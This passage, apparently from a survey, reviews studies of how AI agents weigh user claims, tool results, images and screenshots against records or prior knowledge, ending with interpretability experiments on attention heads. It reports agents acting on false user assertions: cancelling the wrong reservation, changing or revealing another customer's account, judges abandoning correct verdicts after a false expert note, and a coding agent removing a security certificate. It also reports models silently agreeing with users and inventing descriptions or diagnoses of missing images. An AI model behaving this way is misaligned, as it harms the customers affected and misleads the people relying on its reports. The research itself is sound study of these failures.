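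The averages combine models that behaved very differently. When the user stated a false claim, Kimi K3 and GLM-4.7 never acted on it, while MiniMax M2.1 did in 79% of runs, even though the search result contained the number that refuted it.

### Claims about a record out of view

Agents were less careful when the claim was about a record other than the one they were about to change. In another set of 16 requests, a user might ask the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search returned one reservation but a count of two, so the agent had to run another search to see the second.

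Among the 18 agents that normally acted when there was only one match, 65.4% of runs ended with a cancellation or similar action even though the count showed more than one. When the user added "There is only one", the figure rose to 77.6%, and agents didn't look at the second record any more often. GLM-4.7, which never acted on a false claim about the record it had retrieved, looked at the second record in 79% of runs without the claim but 5% with it, and its rate of acting rose from 9% to 95%.

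How the tool displayed the conflict also mattered more here. When the search listed both matching records, the 18 agents acted in only 24% of runs without the claim and 33% with it. For claims about the record in hand, a count and a full listing had nearly the same effect (28% and 29%).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that these agents check a claim against the record they will act on, but accept claims about other records without checking them unless those records are in view. The two sets of requests also differ in other ways. If an order has shipped, the user's claim is certainly false, but an agent that cancels the first of two reservations may happen to pick the right one. The researchers ruled out one explanation by moving the count onto the record itself, and a gap of 34 to 40 points between counting and listing remained.

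Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did far better. They opened the second record whenever the search count showed there was one, and then never acted without asking. They also never acted on a false claim about the record they had retrieved. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93–100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup gives the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent is equally likely to act without asking a question in both cases, so more caution can't help it distinguish them.

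### When the record belongs to someone else

τ-bench itself has a tool of this kind, which finds customers by name and zip code and returns only the first match. The original tasks can't expose the problem because no two customers share both details. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 retail tasks and tested 13 of the older agents. When the tool returned the other customer first, agents changed the wrong account in 23.2% of conversations and revealed that customer's data in 92.7%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran some of these tasks, changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

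Returning every match reduced wrong changes from 11.6% to 5.1%, averaged over both orderings of the customers, but agents still revealed the other person's data in 39.3% of conversations. The researchers also tried a tool that returned no account until the customer gave a matching street address, which made both kinds of harm impossible. When the customer knew the street, agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

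Asking the customer helps only if the answer can distinguish the accounts. In most of the original tasks, the simulated customer had only a name and a zip code. When an agent asked for an email address, the simulator made up an answer, often an address the agent had just listed.

### Silent agreement in coding agents

Coding agents face the same kind of conflict when a user insists on something that the project's files contradict. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, collected six replies to such users from each of 14 combinations of model and harness, and counted how often they went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did, and neither did Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 in the OpenCode harness. OpenAI's Codex did every time, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode.

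The difference between going along silently in none of six replies and in all six is too large to be chance, but six replies give only a rough estimate of how often a product does this. A product that went along silently 30% of the time would have about a 12% chance of never doing it in six replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in OpenCode. Parikh takes this as evidence that the harness matters, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

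In a separate test, Parikh asked 45 models about choices with no correct answer, such as which of two names is better for a cat. Ending a sentence with "right?" made older models slightly more likely to agree than a neutral question did, but made newer ones less likely. Ending it with "maybe?" made all 45 more likely to agree, by 19.6 points on average. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu and colleagues noticed that agents began to correct false claims about famous people's birthplaces only when the user sounded less sure. The two results may differ because only the birthplace questions have a correct answer. A model's response to a confident user in one setting doesn't reliably predict its response in another.

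### Claims backed by authority

A customer may say that a manager has already approved a refund. The closest evidence on how models handle such claims comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), which studied model judges that grade other agents' work and can inspect the results with tools. In one case, the judge queried a database, confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows, and passed the work. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had found some requirements unmet. The judge again confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved, but it failed the work.

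Across four judges and five sets of tasks, such notes reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts. A panel of models compared the runs with and without the note and found that in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge had investigated as before and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. Looking at the evidence didn't protect these judges, whereas agents that opened the second record in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues rarely acted. One difference is that the note gave an expert's conclusion about the whole task, while the customers made a specific claim that a single field could refute.

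The note also had more effect when it asserted a fault than when it asked the judge to look for it, when it used "definitely" rather than "might", and when it came from a domain expert rather than an earlier AI judge.

The notes sometimes helped. When notes contradicted Sonnet 4.6's verdicts, the model abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. At those rates, contradicting every verdict would lower its accuracy only if it was initially right more than about 63% of the time. In about a third of the corrections, the model investigated better. In the rest, it reached the right verdict without doing so.

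Sometimes no available tool can settle a user's claim. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* by falsely blaming agents' correct work for a later problem and keeping the deciding facts in systems the agents couldn't reach. The files still contained evidence in favor of the work, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for proof. The worst of 14 models damaged the work in 60% of runs. In one case, a senior colleague blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent recognized that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it.

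### When the customer is right

Whether an agent should defer to the customer depends on who is in a better position to know. Only the customer can say which color they want, what was in the box when they opened it, or what their phone is showing. The store's systems are the better source on whether a payment arrived, but they are weaker on events that are recorded late, such as a return the customer handed in at a post office this morning. In that case, a missing entry is poor evidence against the customer, and the receipt would be better evidence than either the record or the claim.

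Claims about identity need a stricter rule, because an impostor would make the same claims as the real customer. Lyu and colleagues recommend that the software behind the tools enforce identity checks, so that an agent's mistake can't give a user access to someone else's account. Zhao and colleagues point out that a street address isn't enough to verify identity, since other people may know it.

None of the tests of false claims described here includes an honest customer whose record is wrong, so an agent could score well on them by always trusting the database. A fairer test would store the true state of each order separately from the database and make the record wrong in some tasks. It would also give the agent a way to check the record, such as a carrier's tracking page, and count the honest customers the agent turned away.

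## Images and screens that differ from what the model expects

Tools can return images as well as text. A shopping agent may receive a product photo, and an agent that operates a computer usually receives a screenshot after each action. These images can contradict what the model expects, just as search results can. A model makes a wrong rejection if it is shown a photo of an Adidas-style shoe with four stripes and answers "three" because Adidas shoes have three.

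### How an image enters the model

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Its vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called a visual token. A picture 480 pixels wide and high, cut into squares of 32 pixels, becomes 225 visual tokens. The model takes these and the text tokens of the question as input and predicts an answer, but the answer may not depend on the visual tokens.

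A correct answer about an ordinary picture therefore doesn't prove that the model looked. It can say that a chicken in a photo has two legs without counting them, because nearly all chickens do. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes the problem in terms of the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. A model that ignores the image can come within

I(A; V | Q)

of the lowest possible loss, where *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. Suppose 99% of the chickens in the training photos have two visible legs, 1% have one, and the photo always settles which. The image then contributes only about 0.08 bits per question, compared with 2 bits for a question with four equally likely answers. Training on such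 photos gives a model little incentive to count legs.

### Descriptions of missing images

Leaving out the image shows how much a model can say without it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images in 20 categories, including medical and everyday ones, without attaching them. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

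The descriptions were often specific, down to license plate numbers and expiration dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose missing medical images, such as chest X-rays and skin photos, and repeated each request 200 times. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it reported normal findings, and its most common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If a user's photo fails to upload, a model may therefore report a serious illness without mentioning that it received no photo.

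Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard image and video benchmarks with the visual material removed. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for some of this, since a model that scores 70% on four-option questions would keep about 36% of its score by choosing at random. The questions also contain clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only language model on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

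GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when it answered as though it had seen one. They suggest that the two prompts trigger different ways of answering. A simpler possibility is that the word "guess" leads the model to work less carefully.

These results don't show that models also ignore the images they do receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes that idea as a hypothesis. A blank image is easier to recognize than a wrong one. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, training stopped a model from answering questions about blank images, but the model still sometimes answered when given the wrong image from the right field, such as a different scan. It also declined some questions about valid images.

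### Pairs of original and edited images

To test whether a model uses an image it has received, researchers edit one detail of an ordinary picture so that it contradicts common knowledge. They ask the same question about the original and the edited version, called a counterfactual image. The original tests whether the model recognizes the subject and knows the usual answer, and the counterfactual tests whether its answer changes with the picture. If most errors on counterfactual images match the usual answer, rather than being wrong in some other way, the model is probably relying on expectation.

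*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on edited images of animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards and optical illusions. All five answered every question about the unmodified images correctly, but they averaged 17.05% accuracy on the edited ones. In 75.70% of cases, they gave the answer that would have been correct for the unmodified image.

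| Edited picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bird with a third leg | 1.01% |
| Four-legged mammal with a fifth leg | 2.50% |
| Car logo with a changed feature | 0.44% |
| Shoe logo with a changed feature | 17.57% |

The subject's surroundings seem to strengthen the model's expectation. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, while writing the subject's name on the image lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Resolution made little difference, which suggests that the edited details were large enough to see.

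Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then declined. Models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so the decline doesn't prove that long reasoning does harm. Vo and colleagues also report that the models used their image tools too little, and attribute this to overconfidence.

Some errors come from expectations set by the rest of the image rather than from parametric knowledge. One set of pictures contained newly invented grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. Models often gave the number that fit the pattern for that cell. Other errors may be due to poor counting. A Go board normally has 19 lines in each direction, and a model could miss an added line because it can't count that many accurately.

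### Counting small numbers of parts

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, reduced this problem by using mostly small counts. They made 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears. People saw each picture for only a few seconds but correctly answered 98.9% of the questions about the originals and 97.5% of those about the edited pictures. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% correct on the originals and 49.5% on the edited pictures.

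Models' accuracy on the original pictures poorly predicted their accuracy on the edited ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the originals (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, below the open-weight Gemma-4-31B (64.6%).

The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. These questions were multiple-choice and included the usual count as an option, but the figure was still about 74% when the models wrote their own answers. Ordinary miscounting can't easily explain this, because if the models were off by one equally often in each direction, at most half of their errors would match the usual count.

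The models were much more likely to miss a removed part than an added one, giving the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added. Unlike an extra tail, a missing leg leaves only a gap in the picture. Poor counting also played a role, since accuracy on the edited pictures was 69% when the correct count was two but 20% when it was seven or more.

The researchers then changed the question, the picture or the way the model answered. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on multiple-choice questions about the edited pictures.

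| Change | Accuracy | Share of answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject's name in the question, for example "parrot" with "animal" | almost none | almost none |
| Blur everything except the parts to count | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warn that some images are altered and tell the model to count only what it sees | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason before answering (four models) | +3.8 | −3.2 |

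The first two results suggest that the model gives the usual count because it recognizes the subject in the picture, and that naming the subject in the question has little further effect. Blurring helped less here than masking did in the experiment by Vo and colleagues. The two studies used different models and pictures, and Alzahrani and colleagues point out that a leg or feather left unblurred can still reveal that the subject is a bird.

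The small effect of the warning is the strongest evidence against these models. Under Bayes' rule, a model should often discount the visual evidence in an ordinary photo. Suppose one chicken in a thousand has three legs, and a model distinguishes two legs from three correctly 95% of the time. If it detects three, the chance that there really are three is only about 2%, so "two" is the better answer. If a warning raises the prior probability of a third leg to 30%, the same observation makes three legs about 89% likely. A model that combined visual evidence with its prior in this way would be much more accurate after the warning, but the models' average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. People's accuracy barely changed with the warning (97.8%), because they were already counting what they saw.

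### Crops and close-ups

An agent that doubts what it sees can crop or enlarge part of an image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, covers missing object parts, counts, fashion logos, everyday objects and brain scans. In the scans, they replaced the tumor region with the same region from another type of MRI image, so that the tumor no longer matched the surrounding tissue. They prepared crops and enlarged views of the edited area, without labels or hints about the edit.

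The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the five subjects. The second-to-last column gives the change from the edited image alone when the model was also shown the original. The last column gives the change with whichever of the two close-up views worked better for that model.

| Model | Original | Edited | Both images | Better close-up view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | +7.8 | +4.5 (crop) |
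| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | +0.7 | +11.8 (enlarged) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | +10.1 | −1.4 (enlarged) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | +9.5 | −2.2 (crop) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | +4.0 | −5.7 (crop) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | −8.0 | −5.2 (enlarged) |

The close-up views helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but not most of the open models. Across the eight models tested, cropping lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points and enlarging by 0.2. With cropping, InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual answer slightly less often, but its share of unclear and off-target answers rose by 8.5 points.

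How much close-ups helped also depended on the question. Crops raised accuracy on everyday objects by 4.4 points, and enlarged views raised accuracy on brain scans by 5.3 points. For counting, even the better view lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. If the models had failed only because the details were too small, close-ups should have helped more consistently.

An agent in ordinary use would probably gain less from these tools. Sun and colleagues prepared the views around a region they already knew to be important, while an agent has to suspect a problem and find the right place itself. Their prompts also reminded the models of the usual answer before the question, which probably increased errors. The models got up to 39% of the questions about the originals wrong, so expectation can't explain all of their mistakes.

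### Tool reports that contradict the image

A model can also make the opposite error, giving up a correct visual judgment because a tool reports something false. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B with six visual tools, including text recognition, object detection and depth estimation. They made the agent choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. In 11.8% of the calls, the result changed a wrong answer to a correct one, and in 9.9% it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The rest didn't change the answer.

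The researchers had another vision-language model check a sample of the tool outputs against the images. In 309 cases where the output was wrong, the agent had already chosen the correct answer. It switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This rate is a rough estimate because two rounds of checking disagreed on 35% of the sampled calls. It also isn't comparable with the override rates Yang and colleagues measured, because they planted errors that bore directly on the answer, whereas a faulty detection may be irrelevant to the question.

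Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect in a controlled test. They took photos known to contain a particular object and inserted a false report that the detector had not found it. They then measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the object was visible.

| Instructions to the agent | Correct report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
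| Distrust tool outputs that contradict the image | 0.991 | 0.461 |

Suppose that before reading the detector's report that the object was missing, the model was 99% sure it saw the object. A fall to 14% would be justified only if the detector missed visible objects less than about once in 600 tries, and an ordinary detector is unlikely to be that reliable. The instruction to be skeptical helped, but every object in the test was present, so the test couldn't show whether a skeptical agent would also reject correct reports that an object is missing.

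In this test, text from a tool overrode the image, while with the edited pictures the model's own expectation overrode it. In both situations the models give the image too little weight, but they don't consistently favor either their own judgment or their tools.

### Screenshots and the structure behind them

Agents that operate websites and apps often receive both a screenshot of the screen and a text description of its buttons, fields and other elements, such as the browser's document object model or the accessibility tree that screen readers use. The two can disagree, for example when a price changes after the software records the text but before it takes the screenshot.

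Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, changed the text description and left the screenshot alone. In one case, the highlighted control reads "Reservations" on the screen but "Budget Truck" in the altered text. To exclude models that couldn't read the screen, they also showed each screenshot without any text description. Their main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap, covers only the questions that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone. It is the share of those for which the model switches to the false value when it also receives the altered text. These are results for 120 questions about text on web pages:

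| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Follows the altered text | Perception-Fusion Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 45% |

The models had read the same screenshots correctly, so an inability to read them can't explain this gap. Two people given both descriptions for a sample of the questions followed the false text only 3% of the time.

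Relying on the text can help when the screen is hard to read. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screen, accuracy fell to 54–59%, and a correct text description raised it to 95–100%. The models' error was to rely on the text even when the screen was legible. This conflict is between two parts of the input, so it has little to do with parametric knowledge.

The effect was weaker for icons and switches. Five of the seven models tested identified them from the screenshot in 80–98% of conflicts on mobile screens. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, and OS-Atlas-7B, whose developers trained it to act on text descriptions of screens.

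### Disagreements on real pages

Zhang and colleagues also collected 225 disagreements from 38 unaltered live websites. When the text was a hidden label or tooltip that differed from the visible wording, the four open models followed it at most 8% of the time. When it was an outdated value of the same field, such as an old stock price or clock time, they followed it 38–88% of the time. Outdated values are more dangerous because they look like valid answers. This result comes from only 42 questions on 11 sites, so the exact rates are uncertain.

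On mobile screens, the text sometimes listed elements that weren't visible. The researchers found 114 such elements, which two people confirmed. Three of the open models reported these elements as visible in 75–99% of cases. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-30B, did so in only 19%, although it was among the models most easily misled by outdated values. Such mismatches aren't rare. In an older collection of human-annotated Android screens, 37.4% had at least one element with no valid counterpart in the image.

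### From a misread screen to a wrong click

A misreading matters more if the agent acts on it. In simulated web and Android tasks, Zhang and colleagues told agents to click the element with a particular label, then moved that label to a different element in the text description. Three open models clicked the wrongly labeled element in 80–100% of cases. The agents had to choose an element from the altered description, which made this error more likely.

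How the agent specified a click strongly affected how often it followed the false text. With the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did so in 11% of cases when it gave screen coordinates, 90% when it gave a position in the list and 98% when it gave the text label. But using coordinates didn't fully solve the problem. The agent using them missed its target 43% of the time even without a conflict, and when the researchers added an element that existed only in the text, it clicked where the text placed that element in 84% of cases.

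Agents rarely recovered from a mistake on the first screen of a web task that took more than one click. The three models succeeded 77–86% of the time on tasks of up to six clicks when both descriptions agreed. When only the first screen's text was falsified, agents often recovered (41–63%) if the task normally took a single click. If the task took two or more clicks and the agent followed the false text on the first, it recovered at most 3% of the time, even though every later screen was accurate. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found high recovery rates on HotpotQA. This difference probably arises because a false search result doesn't affect the next search, while a wrong click changes the page the agent has to work with.

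### Classes of misread screen

To describe how agents misread screens, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, sorted failures from existing datasets into eight classes. Four of them concern perception:

- **Screenshot state:** the agent misjudges the overall situation, for instance by treating a page that is still loading as ready.
- **Element existence:** it refers to a button or field that isn't there.
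- **Element attribute:** it mistakes an element's appearance or function, such as whether a user can click it.
- **Element relation:** it confuses how elements belong together, for instance by matching a price with the wrong product.

The other four concern reasoning: ignoring an instruction, contradicting the context, using faulty logic and inventing facts. Under this scheme, an agent isn't at fault if the information it needed wasn't available.

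Gemini 3 judged that three agents made at least one of these errors in 41–58% of their responses. The researchers chose requests that tend to cause errors, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The rates also depend on which model is judging. GUI-Owl-7B's rate was 54.5% according to Gemini 3 but 39.0% according to Seed-1.8. In a separate test against experts' labels, Gemini 3 chose a correct class 81.4% of the time and Seed-1.8 68.8%.

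The classes describe what an agent got wrong but not why. An agent might refer to a nonexistent "Submit" button because most forms have one, because it misread a blurry "Subtotal", or because an outdated text description still listed the button.

### Faults in the software that captures the screen

Sometimes the model reads its input correctly, but the harness has given it the wrong input. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 open-source applications in which agents operate websites, desktops or phones. It attributes 88 of the 335 confirmed failures (26.3%) to defects in how the software observed the screen or located its targets.

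The desktop agent Clevrr-Computer always gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size. The web agent SeeAct gave its model only the visible part of a table, so the model missed a column that required sideways scrolling and concluded that nothing matched the request. In UI-TARS-desktop, the agent located the "send" button correctly, but the program's own transparent status window was on top of it and received the click.

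In 35 of the 88 failures, the software accepted a claim or target without checking that it was real, which is not a capture error. For instance, the phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 detected elements. The model produced that number, and the harness should have rejected it. Conversely, some capture errors are not among the 88. The agent framework cua reported that a key press had succeeded before the screen had finished updating, so the next observation still showed the old state. Shao and colleagues count this as a feedback defect.

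The 26.3% also doesn't show how often such faults occur in use. The researchers confirmed 99 defects from user reports, then searched the other applications for the same mistakes, so a defect that was easy to recognize in code could add many cases to the total. Of the 335 failures, 119 were hard to notice because they produced wrong behavior without an error that stopped the program.

### Finding the cause of a misreading

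Suppose an agent reports that a box on a form is checked, but the live page shows it unchecked. A developer can test for the possible causes in order:

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the screenshot the model received with the live page at the moment of its answer | They differ | Faulty capture by the harness |
| Ask again with the screenshot but without the text description | The model now answers correctly | Reliance on the text description |
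| Show a box of the same size and contrast on an invented form, where neither setting is more likely | The model still misreads it | Poor eyesight |
| Show the same invented form | The model reads it correctly but still misreads the original | Expectation |

The developer has to run the first check before the others, because a model that correctly describes an old screenshot looks just like one that ignores a new one. They should also repeat each question several times.

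Weak visual perception and prior expectation can combine to cause a misreading. A model that reads a box correctly on the invented form may still be only 80% sure of what it sees. If 95% of similar forms have the box checked, Bayes' rule favors "checked" even when the box looks unchecked. To separate the two influences, the developer can enlarge the box on the original form. If the model then reads it correctly, it saw the small box too poorly to outweigh a reasonable expectation. If it still answers "checked" but reads an equally large box correctly on the invented form, it is giving the expectation too much weight.

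## How the two answers compete inside the network

Comparing a model's answers can show that it followed its expectation instead of an image or a passage, but not how the network produced that answer. Researchers study the network's internals to find out how.

### Layers, heads and interventions

For every token in its input, a network keeps a list of numbers, 768 of them in the early model GPT-2 small. The input passes through a series of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds to this running internal state:

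state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part of a layer has several heads, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final token into a score for every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the most likely.

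Because the contributions add up, researchers can estimate how much each head raises the score of one answer over another. But a head with a large contribution may not affect the answer, since other heads can compensate for it. To test whether it does, researchers switch the head off, multiply its output by some factor, or replace its output with the one it produced for a different prompt. If the answer changes and nothing else was altered, the head had a causal effect on it.

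### One head and the capital of Poland

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They looked for memory heads, which promote the memorized city (Warsaw), and in-context heads, which promote the stated one (London).

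In a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, changing one of the 384 attention heads switched most answers. The researchers multiplied this memory head's output by −0.7, so that it worked against the answer it normally supports. The model then gave the stated city in 86.2% of answers, up from 26%, and the memorized city in 4%, down from 43%.

Pushing the model toward its memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorized answers only to 50%. The head also seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general, since the words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to other kinds of facts, such as who developed a product, the model gave fewer memorized answers, fewer stated answers, and more invalid ones.

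### Heads that suppress the stated answer

An attention head can favor the memorized answer without retrieving it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the true answer, "Apple", only 4% of the time, and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model did so 30% of the time.

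In GPT-2, two heads accounted for most of the effect favoring "Apple". Both took their information mainly from the word "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". The researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the stated false word by five, and did the same with three heads in Pythia. This made both models less likely to repeat the false word, and the true answer won in 50% of cases in each.

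Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated this work and found a flaw in the data. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts the model knew, but without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000. After removing the other prompts, they confirmed the main results. They also changed the opening word and, in a separate version, replaced the repeated sentence with a question. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the true answer, as a share of the cases where it gave either the true answer or the false answer stated in the prompt.

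| Prompt | Heads unchanged | Attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine:" and a repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Fact Check:" and a repeated sentence | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Validate:" and a repeated sentence | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine:" and a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question worked about as well as altering the heads, although the question version used a somewhat different set of facts. Much of the model's apparent preference for the stated answer was probably a tendency to finish a repeated sentence the same way. The 94.0% figure also excludes 1,403 of the 4,329 prompts, for which the altered model gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Including them lowers the true answer's share to about 64%.

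The result also depended on which facts were tested. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of those named the answer in the question, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Altering the two heads made the true answer dominant in these categories and in internet and telecoms, but the stated answer still usually dominated in every other category.

The method had much less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model about the size of the larger Pythia. Switching off the one head that clearly favored the stated answer, or strengthening the two that most favored the true one, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that more heads may be involved in this model, or that the scoring method fails to find the important ones.

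### Removing groups of heads

If many heads contribute to the answer, changing one or two may not be enough to change it. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) removed a small percentage of all heads at once. Their prompts were again about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Rome" followed by the question.

To choose the heads, the researchers ran each prompt twice, once as written and once with the stated city replaced by a blank. They then repeated the first run with one head's output taken from the second run and all the other heads held fixed, and measured how much the scores of the two answers changed. Holding the other heads fixed isolates the head's contribution better than a calculation that mixes in their influence. They then switched off the heads that shifted the scores most strongly away from the answer they wanted. The table shows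 how often models gave that answer, in percent.

| Model | Memorized city, before | Memorized city, after | Stated city, before | Stated city, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| Average of eight models | 49.7 | 93.7 | 50.3 | 88.8 |

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues could shift models strongly toward either answer. They had selected the heads using questions about capitals, so questions on other subjects are a fairer test. Removing the same heads raised Llama2-7B's use of memory from 18.8% to 73.7% on questions about official languages, but raised GPT-2 XL's from 37.2% to only 50.9% on questions about which country something belongs to. The researchers acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not test what else the models lost.

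They also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming the true capital and one naming a false capital. The model answered with the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking the flow of information from different parts of the prompt indicated that the model was copying the city from the true statement instead of retrieving it from memory. A model can therefore give its prior answer without recalling it at that moment, although something must still determine which statement it copies.

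Even ordinary recall may not depend on one type of head. *Summing Up the Facts* finds four independent mechanisms whose contributions add up when a model completes a sentence such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". A single mechanism may be too weak to produce the answer, so "memory head" refers to one contributor rather than the place where a fact is stored.

### A single direction for reliance on context

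The experiments with heads do not show whether a network has a more general signal for which source to use. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for one by adding an explicit instruction to the prompt. The prompt states that the capital of France is London, instructs the model either to ignore the context or to use only the context, and asks what the capital is. The correct answer is "Paris" in the first case and "London" in the second. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 reached 85–95% accuracy on this task.

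Since the two prompts differ only in the instruction, the researchers could transfer internal activity from one run to the other and see which layers switched the answer. In each model, they narrowed the signal down to one direction in one layer. A direction is a fixed weighting of the numbers in the state, and it reduces them to a single value. If *x* is the state and *u* a direction of length 1, the value is u · x, and changing it to a new value *c* means replacing *x* with

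x′ = x + (c − u · x)u

Suppose the state has only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The state's value along that direction is 5. Setting this value to 1 changes the state to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the part at right angles to the direction unchanged.

Changing the value along this direction also steered versions of the same models without the fine-tuning, including on prompts with no instruction about which source to use. The value differed clearly between the two instructions only in models that were good at the task. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than a head that promotes place names. But Minder and colleagues searched for a signal that separates two instructions, and their result doesn't show that the value responds to how reliable the context is.

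### Recolored strawberries

Vision-language models allow a similar experiment with pictures. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, built a dataset called Visual CounterFact in four steps:

1. They listed objects with a typical color or size. For some, at least 30% of people in an earlier survey had named the color as a feature, and GPT-4o supplied the colors of others.
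2. They searched the web for pictures of each object on a white background and had GPT-4o choose the best one.
3. They picked a color that a vision-language model considered unlikely for the object. For size, they reversed the order of two objects that differ at least tenfold.
4. They used software to outline the object, then shifted its hue or resized it, keeping the texture and shading in recolored objects.

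This produced 575 pairs of pictures for color and 877 for size. With each picture, the researchers asked either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered the first question correctly for 82–84% of the recolored objects. On the second, they often gave the color in the picture instead of the object's usual color.

To change this, the researchers steered the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state. To get the list, they recorded the state at the last token of both questions about each recolored picture, then averaged the difference between the two states across pictures. Adding this average in several consecutive layers pushed the model toward the color in the picture, and subtracting it pushed the model toward the usual color. The table gives the results for color, in percent.

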